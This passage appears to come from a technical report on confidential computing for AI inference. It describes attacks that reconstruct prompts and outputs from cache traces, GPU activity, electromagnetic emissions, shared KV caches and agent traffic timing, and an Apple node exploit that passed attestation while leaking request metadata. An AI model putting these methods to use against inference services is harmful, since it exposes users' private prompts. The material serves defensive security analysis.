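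### Reading a prompt from memory accesses

An operator can also learn about a prompt without decrypting anything. A tokeniser first converts the hospital's notes into numbers by looking up fragments of text in a table. The table is encrypted, but the host manages the virtual machine's memory and shares the processor's cache with it, so the host can see which parts of the table the tokeniser reads.

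TDXRay, a 2026 attack on Intel TDX, uses these observations to reconstruct prompts. *OTRO* (2026) reports that it worked against an unmodified confidential virtual machine and required only control of the host's software. It traced memory accesses to within 64 bytes, and its reconstructions were over 90% similar to the prompts across several model families. For a hospital, this is worse than many of the physical attacks because a remote intruder who takes over the hypervisor could carry it out.

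AMD reviewed the paper for its own products and said in its response, *TDXRay*, that the techniques are known, documented and out of scope. It advises developers to write constant-time code, whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on secret data. Standard tokenisers don't meet this requirement because, for speed, they look up the user's text in a table. In *SNPeek*, its response to a similar toolkit for SEV-SNP, AMD points to new features in Zen 5 processors that hide ciphertext and performance counters from the hypervisor.

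*OTRO* proposes oblivious memory, which arranges accesses so that their pattern reveals nothing about the input. The simplest version would read the whole table for every lookup. For a table of 100,000 16-byte entries, each lookup would read 1.6 megabytes, which takes 0.16 milliseconds at ten gigabytes a second, so 5,000 lookups would take 0.8 seconds. *OTRO* instead uses a square-root method, where the work per lookup grows roughly with the square root of the table's size (about 316 for 100,000 entries), plus occasional reshuffling. The host can still see how long the prompt is, so *OTRO* also considers rounding lengths up to a few standard sizes.

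Answers can leak in the same way when the server turns tokens back into text. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructs the outputs of local models from cache traces. The model's computation may also reveal information about a text if it saves time by skipping work that the text does not need. With sparse attention, for example, each new token uses only a part of the KV cache that depends on the conversation. *SparLeak* (2026) infers properties of the prompt from GPU activity during prefill and recovers generated tokens during decode. Its attacker shares the GPU with the victim. A confidential GPU normally belongs to one virtual machine, so an attacker there would need a program inside that machine. The paper also tests a defence that adds random choices to the attention pattern, which gives up some of the savings from sparse attention.

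An attacker who can get close to a device may not need access to its software. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), researchers recovered output tokens and some of the meaning of prompts from the electromagnetic emissions of a CPU running a language model. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the processor has to work on plaintext.

Sharing a cache between customers can also leak information. Many servers keep the KV cache of a common opening, such as a long standing instruction, and skip prefill for the next request that begins the same way, so the first token arrives sooner. A customer who guesses an opening and gets a fast reply learns that somebody else recently sent it. Wu and colleagues demonstrated prompt leakage through shared caches in 2025. Attestation does not detect this leak, because the approved server code is working as designed. The operator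 can keep a separate cache for each customer, but the server then has to repeat prefill for every customer who uses the same opening.

### The visible sequence of tool calls

Messages between the user, the server and the agent's tools cross networks that the operator or others can watch. Encryption hides the contents of these messages but not their size, timing, direction or destination. If a server streams an answer one token at a time, the size of each message reveals the token's approximate length.

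*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) collects results from several studies of such traffic:

| What the observer inferred | Reported result |
|---|---|
| The text of a response | 27% of responses reconstructed |
| The topic of a response | 53% of topics inferred |
| Which agent produced the traffic | F1 score of 0.866 |
| Which model produced the traffic | 97.7% balanced accuracy |

An F1 score combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases found, and is 1 for a perfect result. Balanced accuracy gives each model equal weight, so a common model cannot dominate the result. The agent figure comes from AgentPrint, the method in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025). The Whisper Leak study inferred prompt topics for 28 models from packet sizes and timing.

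A classifier that is accurate in tests can still make many errors in use when what it looks for is rare. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations is of the kind an observer is looking for, and the observer correctly classifies 97.7% of those and 97.7% of the rest. Among 1,000 conversations, the observer will probably find the one of that kind but will also flag about 23 others. The flags are too unreliable to prove what a person asked, but they narrow the search to about 24 conversations.

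Agents reveal more than chatbots because they contact a sequence of services. The invoice agent contacts its model, then the supplier's server, the model again and finally the bank. *ANT* (2026), a dataset of agents' network traffic, shows that both a whole task and its individual steps leave recognisable signals. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) tested groups of cooperating agents. The researchers removed every feature based on message size, and the remaining 134, which describe timing, pauses, direction and progress, still distinguished the tasks. Attacks also remained effective when the observer saw only some of the agents' traffic. The researchers conclude that padding packets to a common size would not hide what the agents are doing.

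An operator who runs the host sees all this traffic and the timing of transfers to the GPU. Gu and colleagues found they could tell some of these transfers apart by size. Forough and colleagues list side channels in token-by-token inference among the open problems for confidential agents.

### The price of padding and batching

Some padding adds little data. If every token travels in a 32-byte message instead of about four bytes of text, a 1,000-token answer grows from 4 to 32 kilobytes. This hides the length of each token, but an observer can still count and time the messages.

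Sending tokens in groups hides more but makes the user wait longer. At an assumed 20 milliseconds per token, groups of eight delay the first words by 140 milliseconds, which most people would hardly notice. Holding a 1,000-token answer until it is complete makes the user wait 20 seconds and still reveals the answer's total length.

The server can hide an answer's length by padding it to the next power of two, so an answer of 600 tokens becomes 1,024. If lengths are spread evenly between one power of two and the next, answers grow by a third on average. The model doesn't have to generate the padding, so it uses little GPU time, but the connection has to stay open as if the answer were still arriving. The 600-token answer would take 20.5 seconds instead of 12. Padding a prompt to hide its length from the host uses more GPU time, because the GPU has to process the extra tokens during prefill.

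An agent would also have to disguise its schedule. If a task takes 31 two-second steps and the agent pads every task to 64 steps, the task runs for 128 seconds instead of 62. If the extra steps include real calls to the model, the task also uses about twice the GPU time. Dummy tool calls are harder to arrange, because the bank's server would have to accept meaningless requests, or all traffic would have to pass through a relay that hides its destination. Padding also cannot conceal a payment's effects from the people who receive the money.

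## Services in use and what their designers gave up

Apple, Google and Meta run services that process phone owners' data in the cloud and promise that the company cannot read it. All three were designed to keep nothing after a request is finished, so they largely avoid the problem of changing agent state. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for the models on Apple's phones and computers. By November 2026 it was also serving Siri AI, an assistant that uses personal context and had been in beta since September, according to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026).

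### A server that returns to its measured state

Apple's technical overview *Private Cloud Compute* describes the path of a request. The original servers, called nodes, use Apple's own chips, including the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects cryptographic keys.

1. The phone asks a load balancer for nodes that are ready. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user.
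2. The load balancer proposes a small group of nodes. The phone checks their certificates and compares their attested measurements with a public list of approved releases.
3. The phone encrypts the prompt so that only those nodes can read it.
4. A node decrypts the prompt, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

The attestation covers all the code on the node. Nobody can add code while the node runs, and the model files have the same integrity protection as the code. In terms of the first section's example, the register stays at R₃ because there is no memory file M, so the phone needs only the reference values for each release. The Secure Enclave picks a new random disk key at every restart, which makes anything left on the data volume unreadable.

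Apple's engineers cannot log in to a node or attach a debugger, even during an outage. The node has no general-purpose log, and only statistics that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance can leave it. If a user complains about a bad answer, nobody can look up the request.

Unlike Intel and AMD, Apple includes physical attacks on its servers in the threat model. It photographs the components at high resolution before sealing each server, and it limits what an attacker gains by breaking into one. If each phone encrypted its request for 50 of 10,000 servers, one compromised server could decrypt about 0.5% of requests. The attacker couldn't choose whose, because the load balancer has no information identifying the user.

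### Public logs of approved software

Attestation alone doesn't stop an operator from making a special build for one person. An operator that wants to read a journalist's requests could compile a version of the server that copies prompts, sign it, and give its hash to the journalist's phone as a reference value. The signature would be valid and the measurement would match.

A transparency log is a public list that the operator can add entries to but cannot remove them from unnoticed. Such logs usually use a hash tree, like the one that protects blocks of weights on a disk. For a log of 1,000 releases, a phone needs ten hashes to confirm that a given release is in the tree. A similarly short proof shows that today's tree still contains everything in yesterday's. If phones refuse any node whose measurement is missing from the log, the operator has to list the journalist's build publicly.

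The operator could still try to show the journalist a separate log. Phones and researchers can detect this only by comparing the root hashes they have received. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log's consistency, download each release and run it on a Mac.

A log exposes a malicious release but doesn't prevent its use. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if the relevant software update comes out earlier. Researchers might see the hash of an unfamiliar release on the first day and wait three months to find out what it does. They get compiled programs, with source code for only some security-critical parts.

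### Apple's software in Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud. The servers there use NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. NVIDIA identifies the GPUs as Blackwell. Observer reports that the servers run Apple's most capable cloud model.

Apple counts the host's software, from the firmware up, as part of the trusted computing base and applies its publication rules to all of it, rather than relying on TDX alone to keep out a hostile host. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes an open-source host stack that Apple and Google built for this purpose. This approach partly addresses attacks like TDXRay, in which the hypervisor watches a virtual machine's memory accesses. Approved host software should contain no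 code for such attacks, but an intruder who takes over the host after it has started could still add some.

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in its fleet. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a signing key stolen from an Intel processor, as in the TEE.fail attack, should not be enough to impersonate a node. But Google both makes the Titan chip and operates the data center. If Titan is one of the two roots, this protects users better against outsiders than against Google.

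Apple said in June that the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview. It promised to publish all the binaries and to give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode.

### Google's and Meta's designs

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. Its first uses include suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summaries of recordings (Google, *Private AI Compute*). The phone connects to a server protected by AMD's SEV-SNP (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and the two attest to each other. That server then opens encrypted channels to other services and to the model servers, which run on Google's TPU accelerators (The Hacker News, 2025). According to InfoQ (2025), Google attests the servers behind the first one as it sets up these channels. The phone thus seems to check the first server itself and rely on Google's software to check the rest.

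The TPU's protection is harder to assess than an NVIDIA GPU's. Google has hardened its TPU platform since the sixth generation, but TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google and AMD announced the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, the TPU 8tx, only in November 2026. At the time, Google's documentation still stated that customers could not attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines. Until then, Private AI Compute probably relied on a locked-down platform around the TPU, without a TEE in the accelerator that outsiders could check. In the new system, the AMD processor checks each TPU's identity and settings before letting it directly access protected memory. Google claims almost no slowdown, but important security details remain unpublished.

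| | Apple's own servers | Apple on Google Cloud | Google's Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | All code on the node | Guest and host software, with the hardware in a ledger | Server software |
| Open to inspection | Compiled images, some source code, a research version | Open-source host stack; compiled images promised | Public record of server software, technical brief, audit results |
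| Phone's check | Measurement must be in the public log | Apple must have approved the software | Attested session with the first server |
| Accelerator | Apple's chips | NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs | Google's TPUs |
| Kept after a request | Nothing, by Apple's account | Nothing, by Apple's account | Nothing, until Google adds the planned memory |

In April 2025, Meta announced Private Processing, a service that summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests replies. Its design is closer to Apple's Google Cloud version than to Google's own service. The models run in confidential virtual machines with GPUs in confidential mode, and the phone checks the virtual machine's measurement against a log kept by a third party. An outside relay hides the user's network address, and Meta promises not to keep messages after the session.

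### A tampered node that attested correctly

The best-documented flaw in any of these services was in Apple's. Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, earned $150,000 for reporting it. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), the program that installs a node's software during start-up runs with full privileges but did not check where it unpacked certain files. Anyone who controlled the node's configuration could therefore plant their own files. One function that should have validated the configuration was empty in the source code Apple had published.

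Selmanaj redirected the node's activity records to his own server. The records showed which app had sent each request, the type of task, and the number of tokens in the prompt and answer, according to Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*. They did not contain the text of any prompt. A tampered node and a clean one gave identical attestation results, because attestation covered the installed software but not files added outside the normal installation. Unmeasured state could therefore change the behaviour of a server designed to keep no state between requests.

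The planted files also survived the restart that completes the installation. That restart presumably affects only ordinary programs and leaves the Secure Enclave running, so the disk key stays the same.

The flaw has a severity score of 6.5 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public vulnerability record, lists release 5E290.3 as the fix and all earlier releases as affected. Selmanaj worked only in Apple's research version, not on servers that handle users' requests. The case supports Apple's policy of publishing its software, since an outsider found the flaw without special access. It also shows that measuring all the installed code is not enough if that code can be made to accept unmeasured files.

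Apple also commissions outside audits of how it prepares and checks its nodes. It publishes a report every quarter covering the previous 12 months, and the latest runs to April 2026. The auditor gives no assurance about the AI services themselves. Apple's nodes almost certainly ran the vulnerable software for part of the period covered by the latest report, so a favourable report on procedures doesn't mean the code was free of faults. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google has also published results from an independent audit.

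### What a forgetful server cannot do

A server that deletes everything after each answer also deletes the KV cache, so the phone has to resend the whole conversation with each new question. If a user asks 20 questions and each exchange adds 500 tokens, the server processes 500 + 1,000 + … + 10,000 = 105,000 tokens in prefill, compared with about 10,000 if it could keep the cache.

The memory has to be kept somewhere else, and Apple keeps it on the phone. Siri AI searches an index of the user's messages and files on the device, according to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually*, and the phone sends a request to the cloud only when it is too complex for the phone's own models. This works for an assistant that answers while its owner is holding the phone. The invoice agent from earlier sections couldn't work this way overnight unless some device stayed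 on to store its memory and send each step to the cloud.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced in September that Google plans to keep lasting memory in the cloud. No service already in use appears to offer this kind of memory to the public. Help Net Security has described the design.

1. Each user has a separate encrypted database in Google's cloud. Only the user's devices hold the keys.
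2. When the model needs the memory, a device opens an encrypted channel to a TEE that has attested to it.
3. The TEE decrypts the data in isolated memory and handles the request.
4. It saves any new context, and encrypts the database again.

Attestation covers the program that reads and writes the memory, and the keys protect the contents. Google would not need to provide reference values for the memory. A poisoned note would still carry over into later sessions, as with any saved agent state.

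Help Net Security mentions no check against rollback. A single phone could store the hash of the latest version, but Google wants the memory to be available on devices from smart glasses to laptops, so a user's devices would need to share a trustworthy record of which version is newest.

Separate databases may also weaken the protection against targeting. Apple's load balancer can send a request to any suitable node because no node holds anything about the user. With stored memory, some part of the system has to find the right user's database, and an operator who can see which database it opens can single out that user. If the keys exist only on the user's devices, an agent cannot start a new task while all those devices are off. A company could instead give the key to a key broker, which it would then have to trust.

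### A small loader or a published host

On Google Cloud, Apple trusts a large amount of software and publishes it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the opposite approach, in which only a small program handles unencrypted data. The paper sets out design principles and does not describe a working service.

The small program is a loader that contains no weights or secrets, so its code can be public. It obtains the key to the weights through attestation, as in the earlier licensing example, and runs the model on the user's encrypted input. Everything else on the host passes along data it cannot read. One loader can run many models and should rarely need to change, which keeps its measurement stable. The measurement therefore doesn't identify the model, so a user who wants to know which weights ran needs a separate hash of them.

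How small the trusted part can be depends on the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several arrangements:

- An accelerator with its own TEE decrypts everything itself. The CPU only forwards ciphertext and needs no TEE.
- The CPU and the accelerator each have a TEE. The CPU decrypts the data and encrypts them again for the accelerator.
- The accelerator has no such protection, and the hardware lets only the CPU's TEE use it. Data cross between them unencrypted, and the paper warns that this is not airtight.
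- The whole virtual machine counts as the TEE, with the larger trusted computing base that this brings.

Only the first arrangement could keep all the CPU's software out of the trusted part. NVIDIA's current GPUs need the second arrangement, and their driver must run in the confidential virtual machine. In practice, a loader for these GPUs therefore comes with an operating system and a large driver. The paper recommends starting from an empty software image and adding only the libraries the loader needs.

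The model's owner, the user and the cloud provider each have reason to distrust a loader that one of the others compiled. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer to address this with a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and checks that the result is identical to the published program. Outsiders can learn more from this than from Apple's compiled images, because they can read the source and know that it is what runs.

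The paper cites RAND's recommendation that, for very dangerous models, the TEE itself should resist physical attack. The Intel and AMD processors targeted in the memory-bus attacks do not meet that condition.

A small loader suits plain inference better than agents. If the program that assembles the context and calls tools runs outside the loader, the operator can read and change what it handles. If it runs inside, the trusted part grows with every tool and library the agent uses. A published host doesn't have that limit, but somebody has to examine far more code.

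### The wait before the first message

The phone or laptop has to check the server before it sends anything, and the user can notice the delay. Biderman, Narayan and Ré timed this check in *Mind the Trust Gap*, using a chat program they wrote at Stanford. The program connects a laptop to an H100 and an AMD processor in confidential mode on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The laptop agrees on a new key with the server, verifies the reports from both chips, and then exchanges encrypted messages with counters to prevent replay.

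Attestation added two to six seconds at the start of each chat, including requests to Microsoft's and NVIDIA's verification services. Over a chat with 20 answers, that averages 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per answer. A program could hide the delay by attesting the server while the user is still typing. Encrypting and decrypting the messages added only milliseconds.

Confidential mode lowered requests per second by 22% for a three-billion-parameter model and 0.3% for a 32-billion-parameter one. These are averages over several batch sizes, with short prompts and 48-token answers. Biderman and colleagues conclude that the overhead is negligible for any model above ten billion parameters, but they timed only one model that large. They also found much larger losses with 32 or more simultaneous requests, which a busy service would have.

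The test is good evidence about waiting times but weak evidence about privacy. Azure's virtual machine included closed-source code, so users of the demonstration still had to trust Microsoft. Nobody had audited the prototype, and its developers advise against using it in production.

### What still depends on the operator's word

A skilled outsider can check that Apple's log has not lost an entry, that a published image matches its listed hash, and that the program in the image handles data as Apple claims. SlashGear notes that users can also export a list of the requests their phone has sent to the service.

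Users cannot check for themselves that Apple issues certificates only to genuine nodes, or that it inspected the servers as described. An outside observer monitors the inspection, and the quarterly audits cover the preparation of the nodes, so users rely on other people's statements as well as Apple's. They also have to trust that the relay company doesn't share network addresses with Apple. Apple also supplies the phone software that rejects unlisted nodes, and a special version for one user would undermine the whole check, whatever the log contained.

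Google's service requires more trust in the operator. Google designs the accelerator, writes the software that attests the inner servers and runs the data centre. Its statement that nobody else, including Google, can access users' data is therefore more a description of the design's aim than a claim a phone can confirm for every machine involved. The public software record makes the claim easier to check for the servers it covers.

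A lack of reported breaches is weak evidence that these services are secure. They deliberately keep few records, so an intruder would leave little for investigators to find. Suppose a service has a 20% chance of being broken into in a given year, and the public would hear of one break-in in ten. After a year without news, the probability that a break-in has happened falls only to about 18%. Published flaws are more informative, because they show that capable people have examined the services and what those people could reach.
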